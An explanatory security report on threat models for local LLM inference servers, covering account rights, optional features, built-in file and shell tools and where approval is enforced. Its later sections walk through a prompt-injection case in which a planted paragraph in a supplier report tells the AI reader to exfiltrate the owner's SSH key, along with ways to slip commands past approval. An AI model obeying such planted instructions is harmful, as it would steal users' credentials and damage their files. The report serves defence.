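# Security threat models for local LLM inference servers with access to user files

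## How a local inference server works and what a threat model contains

A local inference server runs a large language model on a person's or organisation's own machine and answers requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use to fetch pages. Widely used examples include llama-server, Ollama and LM Studio. A chat window, code editor or script sends the server some text, and the server returns the model's continuation. The text need not leave the machine, but the same machine usually holds its owner's documents and login keys, and the server often runs with the owner's full rights over them. Since 2026, some servers have also included built-in tools that let a model read files and run commands. Judging whether that is too much access requires a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and which defences the owner relies on.

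### Why people run models themselves

Inference means using a trained model to produce text. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which were set during training. As Tokarev and Itach (2026) outline in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a program loads the weights into memory, converts the input into numeric tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs these through the model's layers. The layers produce a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

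With a hosted service, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, inference runs on the provider's hardware. The provider also decides how to isolate the inference program, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an environment such as a container or virtual machine that limits what a program inside it can reach. An attacker who breaks into that program has broken into the provider's data centre and may expose customers' prompts, but the customers' home folders are stored elsewhere. A person who runs the model on their own computer has to make the isolation decisions or accept the defaults.

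People run models locally for privacy, cost and control. Tokarev and Itach give the examples of a trading firm that cannot risk its strategy appearing in a provider's logs and a defence contractor barred by regulation from sending classified material off its premises. Installing a local server doesn't by itself guarantee that prompts stay on the user's machine, though. Ollama also offers models that run in its own cloud, and it says in its documentation that it processes prompts and responses for those models but doesn't store or log them. A setting turns the cloud features off.

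Much of the local software uses the same engine, llama.cpp, a C/C++ library that loads models in the GGUF file format and runs them on ordinary processors or graphics cards. It has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and its developers bundle it with an HTTP server called llama-server. LM Studio is a wrapper application, a desktop program that puts an interface around an inference engine. According to LM Studio, it uses llama.cpp on Mac, Windows and Linux, and can also use MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, on Apple's own chips. Ollama also uses both. Ollama (2026) previewed an MLX engine for Apple silicon in March, and Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced in June that version 0.30 runs GGUF models through llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach add Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects to the programs that use llama.cpp. A flaw in llama.cpp's core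 may well affect all of these programs, though not when a Mac is running a model through MLX.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a laptop owner runs `llama-server -hf ggml-org/gemma-3-1b-it-GGUF`, an example command from llama.cpp's *README.md*. The program downloads a small Google model from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models, and starts serving it.

The server first loads the model. A GGUF file begins with metadata, including the number, shape and type of the weight arrays that follow. The loading code uses this information to decide how much memory to set aside and how far to read. The metadata normally also includes a chat template, which the server uses in a later step.

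The server then waits for requests. Debian's August 2026 manual page for *llama-server* gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, port 8080. Only programs on the same machine can reach this address, known as the loopback address. Ollama uses the same address by default, but with port 11434. By default, llama-server requires no API key, a password-like string that clients send with requests, so any program that can reach the port can use the model.

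Now the owner types a question into a chat program, which sends it to the server as JSON, a text format for structured data. The question sits in a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user". llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* traces what happens next inside the server:

1. The HTTP library gives the request its own thread, a strand of work that runs alongside others in the same program. This thread parses the JSON.
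2. The same thread applies the chat template, which turns the list of messages into one long string with markers between the turns. A template is a small program in a language called Jinja, with conditions and loops. Unless the owner supplies another, the server uses the one in the model file.
3. The thread converts the string into tokens, wraps them in a task and puts the task on a queue.
4. A separate thread, the only one that runs the model, takes the task off the queue and moves it into a free slot. Each slot holds one request in progress.
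5. That thread gathers tokens from all the active slots into a shared batch, runs the batch through the model, and picks a next token for each slot that is ready for one. It repeats this until the answer is complete.
6. The results travel back through a second queue to the HTTP thread, which formats them as JSON and sends them to the chat program, in one piece or bit by bit.

*A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, by mvysny, includes a sample reply from the server. The prompt was 17 tokens long, and the server stopped after generating 4 more because it had hit a length limit. It put those four tokens, "Here's a thinking", in a separate field for the model's reasoning.

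Whoever made the model file also wrote the template, and so controls how the server assembles every prompt. By the time the text reaches the model, the owner's instructions and any document pasted in with them are a single sequence of tokens, separated only by the template's markers. One process does nearly everything, so the code that parses a stranger's JSON shares its memory with the code that reads the model file. Because the server is written in C++, the programmers allocate and free much of that memory by hand. A mistake can produce a memory-safety error, a bug that lets the program read or write memory it should not.

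Processing a prompt also leaves copies of it behind. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) follows prompts through local servers and the applications around them, and notes that parsing copies the text, the template transforms it, and an application may write it to disk. Protecting the prompt at one of these stages does little to protect it at the others.

At no point in the six steps does the server open any of the owner's own files. It could, however.

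### The rights a server starts with

An operating system generally gives a program the rights of the account that starts it. On Linux, each process has numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel uses to decide which files the process may open. A child process inherits copies of these IDs from the process that starts it, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. Windows uses an access token, an object that holds the account's identity and privileges. Every process that runs on a user's behalf has a copy of the token, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*. Neither check depends on what the program is for, so a text editor and an inference server that the same person starts in the ordinary way can open the same files, and so can an attacker who takes over either one.

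One exception is Ollama's standard Linux installer, which runs the server under a separate account named `ollama` with its own permissions. Another is apps from the Mac App Store, which must run in Apple's App Sandbox and so don't have free access to the home folder. According to Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, this is required only for distribution through the store. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that any app, wherever it came from, needs the user's agreement before it opens files in Documents, Downloads or Desktop.

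On macOS, the protection that privacy permissions give user files depends on how the server starts. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (Eclectic Light Company, 2025) describes how macOS traces a command back to the app responsible for it, so a command typed into Terminal runs with Terminal's permissions. If the owner once gave Terminal access to the Documents folder for an unrelated reason, a llama-server started from Terminal has that access too.

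### The four parts of a threat model

Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treat threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack side and the defence side for chosen data. A usable model of a local server has four parts:

- **Assets** are the things worth protecting.
- **Adversaries** are the people or programs that might go after them, each with a stated starting position.
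- **Entry points** are the places where an adversary's data or requests get into the system.
- **Defences relied on** are whatever the owner assumes will hold.

People tend to leave the last part unwritten, though it is arguably the most useful because it shows what becomes exposed when an assumption fails. For example, if the loopback address is the only thing keeping strangers out, changing that address removes the whole defence.

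In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a threat possible, so a system can face a threat for years before anyone finds the vulnerability. A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. According to Tufts course material, examples include separate processes, containers and the edge of a private network, and calls across a trust boundary often need authentication.

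### A threat model for one laptop

For example, a MacBook owner might start llama-server from Terminal with the default settings and a model from Hugging Face. The Documents folder holds contracts and tax returns. A hidden folder called `.ssh` holds SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers without a password. The laptop also stores browser data, including the cookies that keep the owner logged in to websites. The prompts are an asset too, because people choose local models for text they would not send elsewhere.

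These assets have different levels of protection. The consent system protects Documents. Safari's data requires a stricter permission called Full Disk Access, according to Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*. The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected folders does not include `.ssh`, so only ordinary file permissions protect the keys, and the server can read them because it runs as the owner. A stolen key can do damage well beyond the laptop.

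Five adversaries are worth planning for. Three come from Ibrahim and colleagues, who exclude attackers already in control of the operating system. The other two are a malicious web page and a writer of untrusted text.

| Adversary | Entry point | What the laptop relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A network client | The server's HTTP port | The loopback address |
| A malicious web page | The owner's browser, which can send requests to local ports | The browser's own restrictions |
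| A malicious model provider | The GGUF file | The checks in the loading code, and the owner's choice of source |
| An author of untrusted text | Any email, web page or document that the owner gives the model | The model having no tools, and the owner's judgement of the answer |
| Another program on the same account | The server's memory, saved files and port | Very little |

The network client is the easiest of the five to shut out, but many people have left their servers exposed to it. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that were reachable from the public internet. The network client in their study has to log in first, but an attacker can skip that step if the server has no API key.

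Listening only on the loopback address does not protect the server from web pages, because a page's code runs in a browser on the same laptop. A server can use CORS headers to control which websites a browser allows to read its responses, but llama-server allows every site by default. If the owner turns on the built-in tools, the default allows only sites on the local machine.

A model provider gets its data into the server before anyone sends a request. Ibrahim and colleagues define this adversary by its ability to supply a crafted or malformed file. But a well-formed file can also do harm, through its template or what its maker trained the model to do.

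Someone who writes untrusted text never contacts the server. The owner delivers the text, for example by asking the model to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions. If the model follows those instructions as though they were the owner's, that is prompt injection. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM in the Middle* that systems built around language models inherit the threats of ordinary software and add some of their own. Prompt injection is one of the added threats. On this laptop the worst likely result is a misleading answer, because the default settings give the model no tools. With file and shell tools switched on, the same email could cause the model to access the SSH keys.

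The other program on the account might be a browser extension, an editor plugin or a small utility. It may well be able to read the owner's files already, but it can still gain something from the server. Ibrahim and colleagues used this adversary to test whether prompts can be recovered from memory and from application files after the model has answered. A program that the macOS consent system keeps out of Documents could also, in principle, get those files by sending its request to a server that has both tools and Terminal's consent.

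A threat model also helps in reading vulnerability reports. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one recorded vulnerability, and CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 are two memory-safety errors that Tokarev and Itach found in llama-server. Both score 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number. A high score also doesn't mean that a particular machine is exposed. Both errors depend on a feature that unloads the model after a period of idleness, which Debian's manual page lists as off by default. The MacBook's owner should still update, but with these settings none of the five adversaries can exploit either flaw.

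## Which files and devices the server needs and which it can reach

A local inference server can generate text without administrator rights, an internet connection or its owner's documents, but most desktop installations give it access to the internet and the documents. Its access falls into three groups. Required access is what the server needs to generate text. Convenient access supports an optional feature, such as downloading models. Inherited access comes with the account that starts the server, whether or not any feature uses it. On a personal computer, inherited access is usually by far the largest group, and a list of the server's features is not enough to identify it.

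### The minimum for generating text

A program that works this closely with the graphics card might seem to need special privileges. Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, worked out how few llama-server can run with. Senges was setting up a server for confidential data at Synacktiv, a security company, using OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b model and one Nvidia card with 96 GB of memory. The finished server ran in a container with no network connection, under a user ID with no special rights on the machine. Apart from its own program files and libraries, it needed:

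- read access to the folder holding the weights
- the graphics card's device files, the special files through which Linux programs talk to hardware
- memory, which Senges estimated at about 70 GiB for the weights and one conversation of the maximum length
- one socket, in a folder where the server could create it.

The socket was a UNIX socket, a connection point in the file system that programs on the same machine can use to exchange data. llama-server creates one if the address in its `--host` option ends in `.sock`. File permissions determine who can connect. The usual alternative, port 8080 on the loopback address, doesn't require privileges either, because Linux by default requires them only for ports below 1024.

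Senges also traced which device files the server opened. With CUDA, Nvidia's interface for computing on its cards, these were `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`. By default, every account on the machine can read and write these files, so the server can use the card without running as an administrator. This doesn't let every account read all of the card's memory, because the driver controls what each request may do. An administrator still has to install the driver and make sure its kernel modules load. When Senges blocked module loading before `nvidia-uvm` had loaded, CUDA failed to start.

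That module moves data between the card's memory and the computer's main memory. Senges's model fitted entirely on the card and didn't need this, but CUDA would not run without the module. It was also a security concern, because a single device file covers every card in the machine, and a flaw in it could expose the memory of other people's models. The requirement came from CUDA, so Senges removed it by switching llama.cpp to Vulkan, a graphics and computing interface that works with cards from several makers. CUDA processed prompts between 2 and 9.5 percent faster, but the two generated text at almost the same speed, 217.7 tokens per second against 217.4.

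Two Linux service files, which tell the system how to start a background program, are also evidence that the server doesn't need the owner's files. Debian's *llama.cpp-tools.llama-server.service* starts llama-server under its own account, `_llama-server`, and keeps downloaded models in a system folder. A third-party file for Gentoo Linux, *llama server.service*, sets `ProtectHome=true`, which blocks the server's access to home folders. These files are weaker evidence than Senges's working deployment, though Senges left out document search, connectors and agents to keep the first version simple.

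### What each optional feature adds

The options and defaults below come from Debian's manual page for llama-server.

| Feature and option | Access it adds | Default | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading models (`-hf`, `--model-url`) | Outgoing connections, a writable cache folder and, for some models, a Hugging Face token | Off until the owner names a remote model | Saves a separate download |
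| Model directory (`--models-dir`) | Read access to a folder of models | Off | Clients can switch models without a restart |
| Local images and other media (`--media-path`) | Read access to one folder | Off | A request can name a file instead of carrying its contents |
| Saved conversation state (`--slot-save-path`) | Read and write access to one folder | Off | The model need not process a long prompt again |
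| Prompt logs (`--log-prompts-dir`) | Write access to one folder | Off | Debugging |
| Document search (`--embedding`, `--reranking`) | None, if another program reads the documents | Off | Finds passages relevant to a question |
| MCP servers (`--mcp-servers-config`) | A configuration file, and indirectly whatever the listed MCP servers can reach | Off | Gives the model tools run by separate programs |
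| Built-in tools (`--tools`) | Up to everything the account can read, change or run | Off | The model can work on files and run commands |

Four of these features need only a folder that the owner chooses. MCP servers and built-in tools can reach much more. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for giving models tools that run in separate programs, each with its own access. The built-in tools range from `get_datetime`, which is close to harmless, to `exec_shell_command`, which runs commands with the account's rights. An owner can enable the built-in tools one at a time or use `--agent` to enable them all, along with a proxy that lets the web interface get around the browser's limits on contacting other sites.

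A folder option also gives clients some of the server's file access. With `--media-path` on, someone who can send requests but can't read the disk could have the model describe an image in that folder. A dedicated folder exposes very little, but the owner's whole Pictures folder might expose photographs of passports.

Document search doesn't usually require the server to have permission to open personal files. A separate program reads the documents, cuts them into passages, and sends each passage to the server, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. The program stores these embeddings and compares them with the embedding of a question to find passages worth adding to the prompt. The server still receives the documents' text in requests. If the owner instead gives the model the built-in `grep_search` tool, the server itself needs permission to open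 the files.

Model downloads are easy to turn on without thinking. The example command in the previous section used `-hf`, so that laptop's server already needed to contact the internet and write to disk. The same option also downloads an image-processing file automatically if the model's publisher offers one, so the server has another untrusted file to parse. In October 2026, version 0.6.0 added a Hugging Face browser to the server's web interface, according to *llama.cpp Quickstart with CLI and Server*. A person using the web page, not just the one who started the server, can now choose what it downloads.

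The command line doesn't always show which features are on, because `llama-server` also takes many settings from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. For example, setting `LLAMA_ARG_TOOLS` turns on tools without changing the command. Debian's service file starts `llama-server` with no options and reads its settings from a separate file, so an administrator has to check that file too.

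llama-server has no option for updating itself. Ollama does update itself on some systems: on macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions automatically and installs them when the user clicks to restart. On Windows, both the program and its downloaded updates are normally in folders belonging to the user. This spares the owner an administrator prompt, but any other program running as that user can usually replace the server's files. On Linux, the owner updates Ollama by running the installation script again. Its program files go into a system folder that the server's own account normally can't change.

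llama.cpp's process for handling vulnerabilities doesn't cover some of the features in the table. As of early 2026, its *Security Policy* excluded experimental features and those not recommended for untrusted environments, such as MCP and the router that switches between models. The maintainers ask people to report problems in these features as ordinary bugs. An owner who turns on a model directory for convenience is therefore using code outside the vulnerability process.

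### Which account runs the server

Inference involves the same work on each operating system, but the account that does it varies with the installation method.

| Program | Installation | How the server starts | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Linux, standard installer | Automatically, as a system service | Separate `ollama` account |
| Ollama | Linux, manual, without the optional service | The user types `ollama serve` | Whoever types the command |
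| Ollama | macOS or Windows application | At login | Logged-in user |
| LM Studio | Linux background service | At boot | The user named in the service file, normally the owner |
| LM Studio | Desktop application | From the application, or at login if chosen | Logged-in user |
| llama-server | Package manager or the project's installer | The user types a command | Whoever types the command |
| llama-server | Debian's service | As a system service | Separate `_llama-server` account |

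The instructions on Ollama's *Linux* page create a service account with no login shell and a home folder at `/usr/share/ollama`. They also add the owner to the `ollama` group, which can give the owner access to the server's files but doesn't give the server access to the owner's. This separation depends on ordinary file permissions. SSH keys are normally readable only by their owner, so the server can't read them. It can read a document that the owner has made readable to every account, if every account can also enter the folder that contains it.

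Ollama's desktop versions are easier to install but less separate from the user's account. According to Ollama's *Windows* page, the installer doesn't need administrator rights and puts the program in the user's home folder. On a Mac, the user drags the application into the Applications folder, and Ollama stores models and settings in `~/.ollama`, a hidden folder in the user's home folder, according to its *macOS* page. Both versions can use the graphics processor, which is further evidence that a program doesn't need an administrator account to use it.

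Windows users can also run Ollama as a system service with a helper program called NSSM. By default, a new Windows service runs as LocalSystem, which has more power over the machine than an ordinary user account, so whoever sets up the service should choose a restricted account instead.

A system service can still run as the owner, as it does with llmster, LM Studio's version for machines without a desktop. LM Studio's *Setup llmster as a Startup Task on Linux* gives a service file that contains the line `User=YOUR_USERNAME` and points to that user's home folder. The blog post *LM Studio on systemd linger* calls a system-wide service "weird" for software that installs itself in a home folder, and replaces it with a service belonging to the user. This doesn't reduce the files the server can open, because the account is the same.

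llama.cpp's installation instructions for llama-server list Homebrew, MacPorts, Nix and Windows' winget. In 2026, the maintainers added an easier one-line command, announced in *llama.app*, that installs a single program containing llama-server and the project's other tools. A person who installs the server in any of these ways and starts it from the command line runs it under their own account. The *Security Policy* tells users always to run untrusted models in a sandbox, but following only the installation instructions doesn't set one up.

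Debian's package is better in this respect, but distribution packages can be old. *llama.cpp Quickstart with CLI and Server* lists Ubuntu's package at build 8681, when the current build was 11433, and warns that it will lack newer options. Ubuntu users who want the latest features may install llama.cpp another way, which could leave them without a ready-made service account.

Desktop software normally runs under the owner's account. Running the server this way makes installation simple, lets the owner easily find and delete models, and allows updates without an administrator. These benefits don't justify giving the code that processes prompts access to the owner's personal files, such as tax returns.

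### Why turning features off does not remove the access

When the owner starts llama-server with one local model file and every optional feature off, the process still runs under the owner's user ID. Options such as `--media-path` are enforced by llama-server's own code, not by the operating system. As long as that code runs as its programmers intended, it opens the model file and its own supporting files and does not open the owner's documents.

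An attacker who exploits a memory-safety error may be able to run their own code inside the server process. That code could read the owner's SSH keys and send them over the internet, because the process can open outgoing connections, like most programs the owner runs. Starting the server with `--offline` would not prevent this, because the option only stops llama-server's own code from going online.

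The attacker could also change files. They could add a line to a script that runs whenever the owner opens a terminal, so that their code would run again after the owner had stopped or updated the server. macOS consent rules might still protect the Documents folder, unless the server had inherited Terminal's permission to open it.

A server can inherit environment variables as well as access to files. On Windows, Ollama receives both the user's and the system's variables. On Linux or macOS, a program started from a terminal receives the variables exported there. Developers often keep keys for online services in environment variables, so a key meant for an unrelated script can end up in the server's memory.

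Group membership can give a server even more access. On Linux, people who use Docker, a popular program for running containers, often add themselves to the `docker` group to avoid typing a password. With a standard Docker installation, members of that group can start a container that has administrator access to the whole machine, and any server they start inherits their membership. This complicates one of llama-server's own precautions, `--tools-runtime`, which can run the built-in tools inside a Docker container. This confines the tools more, but the server itself stays outside the container and needs permission to control Docker.

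The server can also keep its access much longer than the owner expects. Ollama registers itself to start at login on macOS and Windows. By default it unloads a model after five minutes without use, but the server keeps running with the same rights. LM Studio saves whether its server was on and restores that state at the next launch. If on-demand loading is also enabled, a request can reload a downloaded model without the owner opening it.

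### Deciding which access to keep

A practical way to classify a permission is to remove it and see what stops working. If the server loses read access to the weights, it can't load the model. If it loses internet access, downloads fail but a model already on disk still runs. If it loses access to the owner's Documents folder and SSH keys, it still generates text, and the only features in the table that stop working are those the owner has set up to use those files.

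The access the server needs can also depend on whether the owner uses it to download models as well as run them. On Linux, Ollama's account needs to write to the model folder because the same server does both. Senges downloaded the weights separately and gave the server read-only access to their folder. This made updating the model less convenient, but an attacker who took over the server could not replace the weights it would load the next time it started.

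## How built-in tools give a model access to files and the shell

A language model only generates text, so it can't open a file or run a program on its own. Built-in tools are functions in the server that read files, change them or run commands when a client passes on the model's request. With all of llama-server's tools on, a model can read the owner's SSH keys, overwrite their documents and run any command that their account can run. By default, the server's web interface prompts the user for approval before each tool call. In the spring 2026 code, however, the server doesn't check for that approval, so a client that sends requests directly can use the tools without the user's approval and without a model.

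### From a tool's description to its result

The owner turns on tools with `--agent`, or with `--tools` followed by a list of tool names or `all`. Debian's manual page warns against using either option in untrusted environments.

Most programs that give tools to models use the same loop. *Tools*, part of the documentation for the command-line program LLM, describes it. The first prompt lists the available tools, and the model may respond with a request to use one. The code that called the model runs the tool, then prompts the model again with the output. This can repeat many times, so the contents of one file can affect which file the model requests next.

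In llama-server's case, the web interface runs the loop in the user's browser and the server does the work:

1. The web interface asks the server which tools are on. For each one, the server returns a name, a short description in English, a list of parameters and a label showing whether the tool can write.
2. The web interface sends these descriptions to the server along with the user's message. It leaves out any tools that the user has switched off in its tool selector, which developers repaired in June 2026 in llama.cpp's *webui: fix tool selector toggle/counter*.
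3. The server applies the chat template, which puts the descriptions and the conversation into one prompt.
4. The model generates text that names a tool and gives its arguments, in whatever format it learned in training. The server recognises this format and returns the request as structured data.
5. The web interface shows the request to the user. If the user approves, it sends the tool's name and arguments back to the server in a new HTTP request.
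6. The server runs the function and returns the result.
7. The web interface adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

The model receives the tool's result as more tokens in its prompt. If the tool was `read_file`, the prompt then contains text from whoever wrote the file, next to the user's instructions.

### What each tool can do

The spring 2026 code contains seven tools. By May, llama.cpp had also added `get_datetime`, according to the *Changelog* of a package that bundles it. Techyon's *Enhancing Local LLMs*, which reposts a discussion from late May, still lists `apply_diff`. Debian's August manual page lists eight tools, with `get_info` added and `apply_diff` removed. The limits below apply to the spring code.

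| Tool | What it does | Limit | Still listed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Returns a file's text, or a range of its lines | 16 KB per call | Yes |
| `file_glob_search` | Lists files whose paths match a pattern, including those in subfolders | 100 files | Yes |
| `grep_search` | Returns the lines in a file or folder that match a pattern | 100 lines of any length | Yes |
| `write_file` | Creates a file, or replaces everything in an existing one | None | Yes |
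| `edit_file` | Replaces, deletes or adds lines in a file | None on size | Yes |
| `exec_shell_command` | Runs a command and returns its output | 60 seconds and 16 KB of output | Yes |
| `apply_diff` | Changes one or more files by passing a patch to the program git | 10 seconds | No |

These limits mostly stop a single result from filling up the model's prompt and do little to protect the owner. An SSH private key is usually much smaller than 16 KB, so one call to `read_file` returns all of it. For a larger file, the tool returns an error with instructions to request a range of lines, and the model can then read the file piece by piece.

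The limits on shell commands also restrict less than they appear to. A command times out after 10 seconds by default, and the call can raise this to at most 60. The server returns at most 16 KB of output to the client, regardless of the call's settings, but the command can still write any amount of data to a file or send it elsewhere. When time runs out, the server terminates the shell it started, but programs that the shell launched in the background may keep running.

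An owner who wants to enable only some of the tools has to consider what each one can do indirectly. For example, leaving out `read_file` protects very little if `grep_search` stays enabled. A `grep_search` call with a pattern that matches every line returns the first hundred lines of the file it names, which is enough to reveal a password file or a key.

A model without `exec_shell_command` can still get commands run if it has `write_file`. It could add a command to the terminal's start-up script, which would run it later with the same rights. To prevent this, the owner also has to turn off the writing tools or keep them away from any file that the system or another program will execute.

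### What the spring code does not check

None of the file tools restricts the model to a particular folder. Each passes the path in the request to the operating system, which applies its ordinary permission checks. A full path to any other folder works, even if the user started the server in a project folder and expects the model to stay there. `apply_diff` was a partial exception because git by default refuses patches that touch files outside the folder it is working in, but `exec_shell_command` could get around that restriction.

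In August 2026, llama.cpp's *ui: CWD for agent* let users pick a working directory for each conversation in the web interface. The tools start in that directory, but the change description doesn't present it as a boundary, and a shell command can still name files outside it. The same update made `file_glob_search` safer by adding a time limit and a guard against symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations.

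Shell commands also inherit the server's environment variables. The owner can use these variables to supply llama-server with a Hugging Face token (`HF_TOKEN`) and the API key that restricts access to the server (`LLAMA_API_KEY`). If both are set this way, a command that prints its environment would return them to the model, and they could then end up in the conversation and in any log or saved chat.

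The code labels `write_file`, `edit_file`, `apply_diff` and `exec_shell_command` as tools that write, and the other three as tools that don't. The server sends this label to the client but doesn't otherwise use it, so the label alone doesn't block any tool call. A client could use it to decide when to ask the user for approval. But if the client asked only about tools that write, the model could read every key and tax return on the laptop without the user's approval.

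Some rules exist only in the tool descriptions written for the model. The `edit_file` description prohibits overlapping changes in the same call, but the code doesn't check for them. A model that sends overlapping changes could damage the file. An attacker who calls the tool directly has no reason to follow the description.

Until May 2026, the server also ignored any tool name it didn't recognise. llama.cpp's *server : validate --tools CLI argument against known tool names* made the server stop at startup and list the valid names when it finds an unrecognised one. An owner with `apply_diff` in an old start-up command will therefore notice that the tool has been removed. If the command uses `all`, the server gives no notice when the list changes, and it enables any tool that a later version adds.

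### Who enforces confirmation

In July, llama-server's web interface by default asked the user to allow each tool execution, according to *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026). The user could allow a tool once or let it run without confirmation from then on. Corona reported that a malicious link could submit a first message in the user's name, and listed keeping confirmation on as one of the mitigations.

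That protection depends on the request coming through the web interface. In the spring code, the part of the server that runs tools accepts a short piece of JSON such as this:

`{"tool": "read_file", "params": {"path": "report.txt"}}`

The server looks up the tool by name, runs it and returns the result. The request has no field for the user's approval. It also doesn't refer to a conversation, so the server can't check whether a model generated the tool call. Any client that can send this request can read a file or run a command, even if the model would always refuse to.

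This makes the tools a matter of network security as well as model behaviour. A cautious model, a strict system prompt and manual approval of every call have no effect on a script on the same machine that contacts port 8080 directly. If the owner has set an API key, it should stop a script that doesn't have it. A program already running under the owner's account gains little from the tools unless the server has permissions that the program lacks.

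Later changes gave the client more control. In August, llama.cpp's *server: add more tool isolation support* extended `--tools-runtime`, the option for running tools in a container or on another machine. A client can also choose where a tool runs by sending an `x-tool-runtime` header. The developers recognised that this was risky. If a client sent a name beginning with a dash, `ssh` could interpret it as an option, which would be enough to run a command on the machine the owner was trying to protect. The server now rejects such names, and a client can use the header to enter a running container but not to create one.

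One of the web interface's own tools, `run_javascript`, has much tighter limits. Developers added it in June 2026 to let a model run code in the browser. According to llama.cpp's *ui: add opt-in run_javascript frontend tool*, the code runs in a sealed-off frame that can't reach the web interface or the server's API. If the code runs out of time, the interface stops it by removing the frame. The tool is off until the user enables it in the developer settings. A model with only this tool can do calculations but can't touch the owner's files, so knowing only that a model can use tools tells you very little about how much access it has.

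Because approval is the client's job, it also varies between clients. Open WebUI, a separate web interface for language models, added tool approval in version 0.11.1. Before that, its only built-in control was whether to attach a tool. Users who move from llama-server's web interface to another client can't assume they will still be asked to approve tool calls.

### A summary request with a hidden instruction

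Suppose the laptop's owner has started llama-server with `--tools all` and received a report from a supplier. The owner types, "Summarize the report in my Downloads folder." Someone has added a paragraph to the report telling any AI that reads it that the summary requires a "verification step", which is to find the reader's SSH key and send it to a certain website.

With confirmation on, the model first generates a `read_file` call for the report. The owner approves it, since it matches what they asked for. The file's text goes into the prompt, and the model may ignore the added paragraph and write the summary. If it follows the paragraph instead, it generates an `exec_shell_command` call with a command that reads the key and contacts the website. The web interface shows this call, and the owner can refuse it before anything leaves the laptop.

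The attack failed only because the owner read the command and understood it. A command involving `.ssh` is easy to notice when the owner asked for a summary, but a malicious command is much harder to notice among the dozens of legitimate ones that reorganising a software project might involve. An attacker can also make the command long, or have the model write a harmless-looking script to a file and then ask to run it. The request to run it would show only the script's name.

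With confirmation off, the attack starts the same way, but the web interface passes on each tool request as soon as it arrives. The shell command runs with the owner's rights, reads the key and sends it to the attacker. Its output goes back to the model, which then writes a good summary of the report. The owner might notice the extra tool call in the conversation, but by then the attacker has the key, and the owner has to replace it everywhere it is used.

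Permanently allowing a tool has the same effect for that tool, and users may be tempted to do it after many harmless requests. If `read_file` is permanently allowed, a private file can enter the prompt without the user being asked. If `exec_shell_command` is permanently allowed, the model can do anything the account can do without a further check.

LLM's documentation warns about the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the three together to steal data, and removing any one of them prevents this. In many systems they come from separate tools, such as one that reads email and another that fetches web pages. `exec_shell_command` can provide all three, because a shell command can open a private file, download a stranger's text and upload data. Removing only the internet connection would protect the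 key in this example, but an injected instruction could still make the model delete the owner's documents.

How often a model follows a planted instruction depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt, so an attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another. Even a low rate can be dangerous for someone who processes many documents. For example, if each malicious document has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

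The attempts also needn't be independent or equally good. Most people who run a local server use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who can guess which model the victim uses can run a copy, test hundreds of wordings in private, and send the victim a single document containing the one that works best. This is a good reason to choose tools based on what would happen if the model followed the attacker's instructions, and to treat the model's resistance as extra protection.

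### How mistral.rs runs shell commands

mistral.rs, another local inference server, written in Rust, enforces approval in the server itself. Its *Agentic runtime for apps* presents the server as a way to run inference and actions in one process, so an application doesn't have to build its own tool loop. Because the loop runs in the server, the server can pause it for approval before an action.

According to mistral.rs' *Enable shell execution*, the shell tool is off until the owner starts the server with `--enable-shell` or `--agent`. Even then, a client that uses OpenAI's request format has to ask for the shell in each request. So an ordinary chat request from another program on the machine doesn't give the model a shell, even if the owner enabled it for something else.

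The owner also sets a permission mode, which mistral.rs' *Permissions & approvals* explains. In `auto` mode, the server runs an action as soon as the model makes a valid call. In `ask` mode, it waits for approval and denies the action if none arrives within five minutes. In `deny` mode, the model can still see the tool, but the server refuses every call. A request can make the owner's setting stricter but can't relax it, so no client can switch the tools back on if the server starts in `deny` mode.

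| | llama-server, spring 2026 | mistral.rs |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the shell | `--tools` or `--agent` | `--enable-shell` or `--agent`, and then the client's request |
| Where approval happens | In the web interface | In the server |
| Default when the shell is on | The web interface asks the user | The server runs the command without asking |
| Time limit | 10 seconds, or up to 60 if the call asks | 30 seconds, unless the owner changes it |
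| Starting folder | The server's own | A temporary folder for each session |
| Sandbox | None | On by default on Linux and macOS, if started from the command line |

The defaults involve a trade-off between asking the user and confining the command. In the example of the supplier's report, a mistral.rs user with default settings would not be asked before the command ran and would depend on the sandbox to keep it away from the SSH key. A llama-server user would be asked, but nothing would confine the command if the user carelessly approved it. mistral.rs is safer with both `ask` mode and the sandbox on, because each can prevent harm that the other misses.

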